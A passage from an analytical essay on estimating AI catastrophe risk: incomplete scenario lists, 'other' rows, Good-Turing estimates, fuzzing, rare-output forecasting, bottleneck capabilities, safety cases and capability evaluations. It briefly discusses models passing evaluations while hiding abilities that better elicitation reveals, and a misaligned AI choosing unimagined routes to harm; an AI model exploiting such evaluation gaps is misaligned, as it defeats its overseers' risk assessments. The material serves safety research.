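| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1001% | 99.9% |

The same gap in the list is a trivial part of the risk in the top row and almost all of it in the bottom row. Incompleteness is therefore a much stronger objection to a claim that a system is very safe than to a claim that it is dangerous. Missing scenarios would outweigh an estimate of 1 in 20 only if their combined probability were more than 1 in 20. A critic who says that it is has also made a risk estimate, and should give some reason for it.

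Severity matters as much as probability. The firm with the e-mail agent expected to lose 101,500 dollars a year. Suppose its assessors missed a scenario that happens once in 1,000 years. If that scenario costs 2 million dollars, it adds 2,000 dollars a year, or 2 percent of the new total. If it costs a billion dollars, because the agent's mistake spreads to every customer's systems, it adds a million dollars a year, or 91 percent. In both cases the missing scenario accounts for about 1 in 200 of the firm's costly incidents, so someone who counted incidents would think the list nearly complete.

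Leaving out a harmful scenario can only make the total too low, since no scenario has a negative probability. Mistakes in the listed scenarios can go either way. If the model actually obeys one hidden instruction in ten, rather than the estimated one in five, the listed loss falls to 50,750 dollars. Adding a forgotten scenario worth 30,000 dollars a year would bring the true total to 80,750 dollars, still below the firm's estimate. So an incomplete estimate is a lower bound only if the listed scenarios are not overestimated. Assessors also overstate the risk when they overlook a way to stop an accident, such as a reactor crew regaining control. Garrick wanted reactor studies to describe recovery as carefully as they describe damage to the core.

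### A row for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" row to the table for scenarios the model leaves out. They call the resulting set of scenarios "logically complete", since anything that happens is either on the list or in "other". The evidence for Bayes' theorem can include the clean record of every similar plant, so 100 reactors running for ten years supply 1,000 reactor-years of evidence.

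The strength of this evidence depends on how many years it covers. Suppose, using invented figures, that two analysts agree that unlisted accidents happen either once in 10 years or once in 10,000 years. The first considers the two rates equally likely, while the second gives the higher rate a 1 in 100 chance. After *t* years without such an accident, each analyst multiplies the probability of the higher rate by 0.9ᵗ and that of the lower rate by 0.9999ᵗ, then rescales the two to add up to one. The average of the two rates, weighted by these new probabilities, is the analyst's estimate of the chance of an unlisted accident in the coming year.

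| Years without an unlisted accident | First analyst's estimate | Second analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 910 |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 30 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 10,000 |

The two estimates converge after a century of experience, but after three years they still differ by a factor of 50, nearly all of it due to different starting opinions. Three years is a long time for a frontier AI model to stay in service, and experience with earlier models helps only as far as the new one resembles them.

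### Odds on events nobody can describe

Carpenter and colleagues have a more basic objection to putting a number on events that nobody has thought of. An analyst can add the probabilities of separate events to get the probability that one of them happens, but only, they argue, if the analyst can describe the events well enough to tell them apart. They concede that probability theorists disagree about the foundations here. Medicine needed more than a century of work on diagnoses, laboratory tests and reporting systems before anyone could count and compare the injuries that drugs cause, and nobody has done the same for AI catastrophes.

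Total risk, on their account, is the sum of the risks from their three groups of catastrophes: observed, imagined and never imagined. Analysts can estimate the first group from records, and they can at least ask experts about the second. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want to move events from the third group into the second, and they propose a routine for doing it:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
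2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into a new total.
5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle begins again.

This is modeled on an American terrorism insurance program, which asked insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened. The request specified the amounts of explosive and cesium and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which of their customers the cesium would reach.

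In the simplest version of their mathematics, a type of catastrophe with yearly frequency λ and average cost ξ adds λξ to the expected loss. An analyst who does no organized speculation will still pick up some share π of this from casual thinking, and will underestimate the loss by

(1 − π) λξ

If a 10-billion-dollar catastrophe happens once a century on average and the analyst counts 30 percent of the loss, the estimate of expected annual loss is 0.7 × 0.01 × 10 billion = 70 million dollars too low.

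This result depends on generous assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, although no underwriter can check a figure against a catastrophe that never happened. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that frightening stories can inflate estimates. They address this by separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters who price them, so that the underwriters are free to call a vivid story very unlikely.

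It is also unclear how fast the third group would shrink. A bombing on one street corner at eleven o'clock on one Tuesday has a probability near zero, so a story about it is useful only if it stands for a class of attacks. A few hundred stories might cover most of what matters if each stands for a broad class, but writers could continue forever if each covers little beyond itself. Carpenter and colleagues allow for both possibilities and don't say which is more likely. They also warn that writers may stay close to stories they already know, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions because nobody has imagined them, which would be a reason to keep some of the stories secret.

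### Is the "other" row just a guess?

The agency's total covers only the first two groups, however many scenarios it writes. Carpenter and colleagues leave the third group out of the estimate, while Kaplan and Garrick would quantify it.

Kaplan and Garrick seem to be right on the narrow point about probability. The "other" row has a clear meaning, even though nobody can describe the individual events in it. A firm can define it as "a loss of more than a million dollars from a cause that is not on the list" and check at the end of the year whether one occurred. People can bet on that, so they can give it a probability. Carpenter and colleagues' own equation for total risk includes a term for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, which makes sense only if that risk has some size, known or not.

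However, the number is much less useful than the others in the table, because a clean record is little evidence of how severe a loss could be. The row could be split by size of loss, with one row for unlisted losses above a million dollars and another for those above a billion. This would fix the definition but add no evidence about the larger losses. Engineers also can't design a safeguard for unlisted losses, except for general measures that limit the damage from any cause.

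The contents of the "other" row also depend on who wrote the rest of the list. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) points out that different methods of listing can give different scenarios for the same problem. If one team lists leaks through web searches and another forgets them, the second team needs a larger "other" row but has no way of knowing this. If it copied the first team's figure for "other", that figure would be too low by the amount the forgotten leaks should add.

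AI researchers have estimated how much risk lies outside a list of named scenarios. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance who were contacted. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible. The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10 and 12.5 percent each, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. If that figure is right, "other" is the largest single category, but the total risk is only a quarter higher than the risk from the named scenarios. This is weak evidence, because "other" included scenarios that the respondents could have named themselves, individual answers varied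 widely, and nobody can check the 20 percent against events.

Including the row is still better than leaving it out, which amounts to entering zero, almost certainly a worse guess. But if "other" is the largest figure in the table, the total mostly reflects what the assessors believed before they began, and very little of their work on the listed scenarios. Statistical methods that estimate unseen events from the pattern of seen ones might provide a better basis for the figure. The row also doesn't solve Ord and colleagues' problem, because the assessors may have estimated the row itself incorrectly.

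### Does this make every risk look bigger?

Ord and colleagues consider several forms of the objection that nobody can ever call anything safe if any argument might be flawed and any list might be incomplete.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk estimate as raise it. That is true in general, but if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, practically any other figure would be higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. The correction matters much less for larger estimates, since adding 0.001 percentage points to a 10 percent risk barely changes it. It also matters little when the stakes are low. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same chance of a house fire doesn't.

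Ord and colleagues answer another objection, that no argument can ever remove the doubt, by arguing that a second, independent argument can shrink it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The collider's defenders did something similar when they argued that black holes would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars. Two lists of AI scenarios would give much less protection if their writers had read the same papers, since they would probably leave out the same things.

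This reasoning might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two fears cancel. This answer works for pencils but less well for releasing an AI agent with internet access, because people already know several ways in which such agents cause harm, and the unlisted harms of releasing it need not match those of keeping it back. The same difficulty affects Kaplan and Garrick's point that every alternative to nuclear power has an incomplete list of its own, since one incomplete list can be missing far more than another.

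Price discusses a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough threatened loss would make any probability, however tiny, a reason to stop. He calls this a reasonable point but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities researchers claim are far from tiny. That is a fair defense of taking AI risk seriously. It also limits how much unlisted scenarios can matter, because someone who already puts the listed risk at 10 percent hardly needs them to justify caution.

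Finally, Ord and colleagues apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk then becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million, still about a hundred times the reported figure. A developer who claims a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe would face the same correction. To bring it down, the developer would need evidence that the risk stays small even if the scenario list is wrong, and a longer list alone can't provide that.

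## Can the unseen part be estimated from what has been seen?

An assessor who adds a row for unlisted scenarios needs a probability for it. The list offers some evidence, because a search that keeps finding new kinds of failure has probably missed more than a search that keeps finding the same few. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to use such evidence while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Good published the method in 1953.

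### Counting the types that appear once

The missing mass is the probability that the next observation belongs to a type nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where *n* is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. Suppose testers run an AI agent 1,000 times and find 40 types of failure, at most one per run, and 12 of these types appear in only one run. The chance that the next run shows a new type is about 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent.

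Of the 1,000 runs, 12 showed a type of failure that no other run showed. Each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999, so the chance that the next run shows a new type should also be about 12 in 1,000. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is, but the next run must come from the same source as the earlier ones.

The 3/*n* rule applies when testers have seen no failures, whereas Good-Turing uses the pattern of the failures they have seen. The Good-Turing estimate is still rough when there are few rare types. If six other types appeared exactly twice, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 percent.

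Ecologists also estimate how many types are missing, using a formula called Chao1:

missing types ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types that appeared twice. Here that gives 144/12 = 12 missing types, which share the 1.2 percent between them. This is best read as a minimum, since any number of much rarer types could exist without showing up in 1,000 runs.

Both results depend on how the testers define a type. If they sort the 12 rare failures into three broader types with four cases each, f₁ drops to zero and so does the estimate, although the agent's behavior has not changed.

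### Software testing as a search for species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these formulas to software by comparing testing to a survey of rainforest insects. A fuzzer does the testing by feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the insect's species.

He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, software that many browsers use to read images.

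| Time | Inputs tried | Paths taken by exactly one input | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in 10 million |

After 12 hours, an engineer could expect a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the expected wait was 15 minutes, which might be a reason to stop. AFL found no crashes all week. An input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so the last column is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause a crash, which is more informative than reporting that the fuzzer found nothing.

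Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. The Chao1 formula gives about 6,400 paths from the 12-hour figures and about 5,200 from the 24-hour figures. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392.

Böhme also describes a kind of gap that the counts cannot reveal. Many of Madagascar's species live nowhere else, so a survey of the world's rain forests that skips Madagascar will miss them, however carefully it counts insects elsewhere. Similarly, some code runs only when a file begins with a particular identifying number, and a fuzzer that never produces that number never reaches the code. Tests of an AI agent would have the same kind of gap if the agent misbehaved only in a language the testers don't use.

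### When the search adapts

AFL doesn't sample at random. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and tries variations of it, which makes related discoveries more likely. About six hours into the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths found seemed to be leveling off near 3,000, but then it rose sharply, so an estimate of the total made just before the rise would have been far too low.

In 2018 Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries became rarer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk when a fuzzer adapts in this way. An engineer who stops testing once the estimate falls below some limit might have to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls below it.

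When Lee and Böhme (2025) switched off a fuzzer's adaptive features in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, they found that Good-Turing estimates were usually too high rather than too low. One input can reach many new pieces of code, and the usual method counts each piece separately. Lee and Böhme count the inputs instead. An AI agent can also fail in several ways during one long run. If the 12 rare failures had all occurred in the same five runs, counting runs would give an estimate of 0.5 percent instead of 1.2 percent.

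With the adaptive features back on, one estimator designed for such fuzzers gave estimates more than 100 times too low on all eight programs. The improved version of another gave estimates about 30 times too high on average. Most new code that a fuzzer reaches contains no bug. On four programs with known bugs, and without adaptation, even the improved estimate differed from the true chance of finding a bug by about 40 to 350 times that chance. So a low estimate can be reassuring when the sampling is fixed, but a high one doesn't mean that the fuzzer will soon find a bug.

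Like AFL, red teams who test AI systems follow up whatever succeeds, so their records are a poor basis for a Good-Turing estimate. A random sample of ordinary use would be better, although it would contain few deliberate attacks.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may know which failure to fear and want to know whether it will happen among billions of queries, even though it never happened in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem, the chance that a small model produces one particular token. They compared two methods. One extrapolates from the scores the model gives the token on ordinary inputs. The other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token likely, then adjusts the estimate to correct for that search. For example, if the search makes a failure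 1,000 times as common, each failure counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Importance sampling had the lower average error in their tests. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that produces them, so the estimate is zero.

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a single query leads to a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an unsafe version of the model and reweight the samples. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5 percent chance of including a harmful answer.

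Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what will happen as the number of queries grows. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. This can be tiny but is rarely zero, so a query that failed to cause harm in testing still provides information. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests how the riskiest queries should behave. If *p* is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

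−log p ≈ c / nᵏ

where *c* and *k* are constants. The researchers fit them to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the trend suggests that 100,000 queries would include one that draws a harmful answer about one time in ten.

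To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolates from average queries.

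Despite those figures, some forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If this average and the 72 percent refer to the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. A smaller experiment with full answers gave better results.

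Jones and colleagues made forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and did not study attackers who adapt.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the chance for 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

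Their analysis explains why the forecasts can err in either direction. Random noise usually pushes them up, which fits the small share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. But a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation pushes them down. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred. If the model's responses to common prompts reveal little about how it handles rare ones, no formula fitted to the common prompts can correct the underestimate.

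Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, training that changed the model as little as possible gave a median improvement of a factor of 3.3.

These methods all start with somebody naming the failure to measure, so, like forecasts of capabilities, they can't show how many scenarios are missing.

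### Has the list of AI risks stopped growing?

Lists of risks might show whether few scenarios are left to find. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks into a database at MIT, and the team has kept adding to it. The database sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and divides these into subdomains.

| | First version, August 2024 | Version of March 2026 |
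|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 43 | 74 |
| Entries | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |

The number of entries more than doubled, but the researchers added only one subdomain, for risks from multiple interacting agents. At the subdomain level, new sources mostly repeat old ones. Jackson and colleagues also note that many entries overlap.

However, the subdomains are very broad. One covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so hundreds of new attack scenarios could fit under it without a new heading. The entries have the opposite problem, because two documents that describe the same risk in different words produce two entries. A better test would sort the entries into classes narrow enough to estimate and count how many classes appear in only one document.

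The one new subdomain, multi-agent risks, is also a reason for caution. Only 7 percent of the frameworks mention it, yet the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 belongs there. An assessor who had judged the 2024 list complete because it looked comprehensive would have had no heading for that attack.

Slattery and colleagues have been accepting fewer new documents. They accepted 22 of the 44 that experts recommended between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of 78 from then until December 2025. But they rejected documents for reasons such as covering only one kind of risk or not being an original framework. A rejected document could still describe a new risk, so the apparent saturation may not mean that few new risks remain.

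Applying Good-Turing to the subdomains gives an even more reassuring estimate, but Slattery and colleagues created the subdomains to fit these documents, so it would be surprising if many entries didn't fit any of them. AI welfare, one of the least common subdomains, appears in 3 percent of the frameworks, or about two. If no subdomain appears in only one framework, the estimated chance that the next framework will add a new subdomain is zero.

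The sources are not independent, either. Thirteen of the first 43 documents came from following citations to and from other documents. Suppose ten papers name 50 risks, 10 of which appear in only one paper. If ten later authors each copy the risks from a different one of these papers, every risk appears at least twice, and the Good-Turing estimate falls to zero even though nobody has searched for new risks.

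Saturation would show that people writing about AI risk have mostly run out of new headings, which would help an assessor avoid leaving out a well-known risk. It wouldn't show how much harm will come from outside those headings, because writers choose risks that seem important or interesting, not in proportion to how often they happen. A Good-Turing estimate from these documents gives the chance that the next document will mention a new kind of risk, but a risk assessment needs the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind.

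### When the system changes after the test

Even a fair sample goes out of date. Suppose the agent from the first example gets an update, after which it behaves as before in 95 percent of runs and in some new way in the other 5 percent. The chance that the next run shows a new type of failure could then be as high as

0.95 × 1.2% + 5% ≈ 6.1%

or five times the estimate, and the 1,000 earlier runs would contain no sign of this. New uses and attackers who switch routes can have the same effect.

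Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously after release and revising the forecast as new queries arrive. This should work well for gradual changes and for harms that begin small, but it offers much less protection if the first sign of a change is a disaster.

### Rare failures that cost the most

The Good-Turing argument also works for harm. The total cost of the failures whose types appeared only once, divided by the number of runs, estimates the expected cost per run from types nobody has seen. If the 12 rare failures in 1,000 runs cost 12,000 dollars in total, the estimate is 12 dollars a run.

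Now suppose another type of failure happens once in 100,000 runs and costs 100 million dollars. It adds 1,000 dollars to the expected cost of every run, over 80 times the estimate, but only 0.001 percentage points to the missing mass. It has about a 1 percent chance of showing up in 1,000 runs, so if 100 teams each tested the agent 1,000 times, about 99 would miss it and report figures near 12 dollars. The remaining team would report about 100,000 dollars. Every team's figure would be far from the true expected cost, even though the average of all the reports would be about right.

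A team would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing this failure at least once. Importance sampling could reduce that number, but only if the team knew what to look for. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

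## Does a short list of necessary capabilities bound the space?

When sampling can't rule out rare disasters, defenders of enumeration try to limit the risk from missing scenarios by looking for a bottleneck capability that every route to a given severe harm requires. If nobody can get that capability, all of those routes are blocked, including the ones the list leaves out.

### The bottleneck inequality

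Suppose a bank keeps gold in a vault, and thieves could bribe a clerk, hack the bank's computers or pose as inspectors. A consultant lists 1,000 such plans and gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds could then be as high as 10 percent, and the consultant has surely missed some plans. But suppose every plan, listed or not, needs the code to the vault door, and the thieves have a 1 in 500 chance of getting it. The chance of losing the gold is then at most 1 in 500.

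In general, let H be the severe harm, and let B mean that the bottleneck capability is available to somebody who would use it to cause that harm. If every route needs B, then

P(H) = P(H and B) = P(B) × P(H | B) ≤ P(B)

The formula doesn't include the number of routes. A defender can therefore accept that inputs, uses and combinations of systems are endless, and that attackers look for gaps, and still set an upper limit on the total. Grouping known scenarios into classes can't set such a limit, because the classes may leave out routes nobody has imagined.

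Many harms require several abilities at once, which can further lower the upper limit on their probability. Suppose a weapon requires technical knowledge, laboratory skill and rare materials, and a would-be attacker has a 10, 20 and 5 percent chance of getting them, respectively. The chance of harm is at most 5 percent, the smallest of the three. If the three are independent, it is at most 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. But they may well be linked, since money can buy both skill and materials, and a better AI model might supply both knowledge and skill.

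B also has to cover every source of the ability. A government weapons laboratory has its own experts regardless of what language models can do, so testing a model can't bound the harm that laboratory might cause. Tests can at best bound the harm that AI adds, by showing that people who lacked the ability before still lack it when using the model.

### Routes that avoid the bottleneck

A thief who tunnels through the vault's floor doesn't need the code. Unless the defender can exclude every such route, the inequality needs another term:

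P(H) ≤ P(B) + P(harm by a route that avoids B)

If the chance of a successful tunnel is 1 percent, the upper bound rises from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, and a better lock on the door would hardly lower it.

For an AI model, suppose testers put the chance that B is available at 1 in 10,000. Experts are 95 percent sure that every route needs B, and they think that if they are wrong, the chance of harm by another route is 1 in 100. The leftover term is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

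| | Chance that B is available | Leftover term | Ceiling on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Testers cut the chance of B tenfold | 0.1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 5.1 in 10,000 |
| Experts become 99.5 percent sure instead | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

More testing of the model barely helps, because most of the remaining risk depends on whether the experts have overlooked a route, which is again completeness uncertainty. But ruling out B reduces this uncertainty, because only routes that avoid B remain. If unlisted scenarios carry a 1 percent risk and nine-tenths of that depends on B, ruling out B reduces it to 0.1 percent.

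The size of the leftover also depends on how broadly the assessor defines B. If the firm with the e-mail agent defines B as the ability to send a file outside the firm, the agent could still leak records through its web searches without B. If the firm defines B as the ability to send out any information, every leak by the agent requires B, but so does answering a customer's e-mail. A broader definition makes B more likely to be necessary, but it also makes a useful AI system more likely to have B.

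### How developers use bottlenecks

Several AI companies already base decisions on this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its member developers' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In a bottleneck assessment, experts study past cases and identify a barrier that keeps most people from causing some severe harm, such as the laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon. The developer then tests whether the model removes that barrier. If novices using the model still do far worse than experts on the key technical tasks, the developer can conclude that the barrier remains and that the model would pose little risk even without safeguards. This conclusion assumes that people well below expert level can't cause severe harm.

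Testers often use a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, because attackers can get around refusals. They may also treat the result as valid only for a limited time, since users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. If the model gets past every barrier the experts named, the developer may add safeguards or run a threat simulation. In a simulation, people attempt a safe imitation of much of the attack, with and without the model, so the result doesn't depend on the experts having named the right barrier.

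Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns bottlenecks into critical capability levels, thresholds at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Google examines the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm along those paths. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research done by AI. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels to give itself time to respond. It treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk.

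The inequality covers only "foreseeable" paths to harm. If every foreseen path requires a certain capability, a model's level of that capability limits the harm it can do by those paths, but an unforeseen path might not require it. Google says it continues to look for other kinds of risk and monitors its models after release. This should catch some unforeseen paths, though perhaps only after somebody has used them.

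Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the whole argument for cyberattacks, step by step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, meaning that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. A developer would make it in five steps:

1. Divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
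2. Describe the conventional attacks that matter most, each with an attacker, a method and a target.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for the skills those attacks need.
4. Measure how well people of different skill levels do on the tasks unaided.
5. Show that the model can't raise an attacker to the next level of skill.

In their example, the attacker has no technical training and wants to break into power or water systems, and the model must not make this person as capable as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Developers need to test at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that fails those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This greatly reduces the number of attacks to list, but it works only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems' skills develop unevenly, so a model might fail an easy attack and still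 manage a harder one.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a leftover category, novel attacks. Together with conventional attacks, it covers every attack by definition, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row completes their table. The capability tests cover only conventional attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack that resembles nothing known. For novel attacks, the developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that this could fail because harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and because a company loses money by withdrawing its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

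The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. This could make a big difference. If a safety case rests on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

### Starting from the harm

Assessors can also begin with a severe harm and work backwards to what it requires. Safety engineers draw this as a fault tree, which joins causes with "and" and "or". Suppose a harm can come about in two ways, one needing A and B and the other needing C and B. Then

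harm = (A and B) or (C and B) = B and (A or C)

B is a bottleneck because it stands outside the brackets. If somebody finds a third way that needs only D, the tree becomes

harm = [B and (A or C)] or D

and B is no longer necessary.

Working backwards from outcomes looks promising because few mechanisms can kill millions of people. The familiar ones are mostly disease, war, famine and the collapse of power and water supplies, and people's need for food and clean water doesn't change with each new AI model. A list of outcomes may therefore stay nearly complete even as the number of routes to them grows.

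However, a short list of outcomes doesn't guarantee a short list of bottlenecks. Every deliberate epidemic needs a pathogen, but a famine can follow from a drought, a blockade, a crop disease or a banking crisis, and no single ability is needed to cause all of these. The list of outcomes is short partly because some of its items, such as famine, are very broad.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm. In one of their backward examples, mass manipulation of society requires an advanced understanding of human psychology, which requires strong reasoning and knowledge of how people behave. They call it impossible to list every way that AI could cause harm, but argue that assessors can "bound and structure" the space by covering four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do,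 and the parts of society it could affect.

They also use the term "bottleneck analysis", but for a different purpose. The assessor picks one aspect of the system, such as a particular kind of reasoning, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. This is a good way to find scenarios for the list, but it can't show that the system is unable to cause a particular harm, which is what a developer's bottleneck assessment tries to show.

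Wisakanto and colleagues then have assessors consider aspects in pairs, because some harms need a combination. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to try them all, so for those they suggest collecting known and imagined threats. In their example, logical reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a computer system could together allow attack planning that no two of them would. Their four aspects are therefore a checklist that makes the search more thorough, but they do not set an upper limit on any probability.

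### Have the experts found the right bottleneck?

Experts usually identify bottlenecks by studying how people have caused harm or tried to, so a capability may look necessary only because every known route uses it. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise this problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. AI systems learn from different material and in different ways than people do. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts would miss.

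Some bottlenecks can be identified without surveying past routes. An epidemic needs a pathogen, for example. But such requirements are seldom abilities of a language model, which is what developers test. It is much less certain that an attacker needs a model that matches an expert's score on a virology exam. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar example. Experts agree that thinking up new biological threats is one bottleneck, but a model that fails tests of this ability could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

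The Forum adds that developers usually assess one model at a time. Suppose an attack needs good ideas and careful execution, and one model can supply only the ideas while another can supply only the execution. Each passes its assessment, but someone who uses both has everything the attack needs. A developer could test its model together with other companies' models, but not with models that don't exist yet.

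### Does failing a test prove inability?

The inequality is useful only if the assessor knows that P(B) is small. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish this, because a model that has an ability may still fail if the testers don't know how to bring it out. They cite tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when allowed several attempts.

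Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed test is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some ability, and the test would miss the ability 30 percent of the time. A model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 percent.

To bring this down to 1 in 1,000, the test could miss the ability no more than about once in 250 times. Nobody had a good estimate of the miss rate for the buffer overflows until the second team came along.

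For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators may not need to discover everything a model can do, as long as they are better at it than attackers. Developers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model with weaker safety training and the ability to fine-tune for dangerous tasks. Goemans and colleagues add that developers can set thresholds low enough to leave room for later improvements in tools and prompts. These measures should work fairly well against amateurs, but a government's hackers might match the evaluators, particularly if they steal the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

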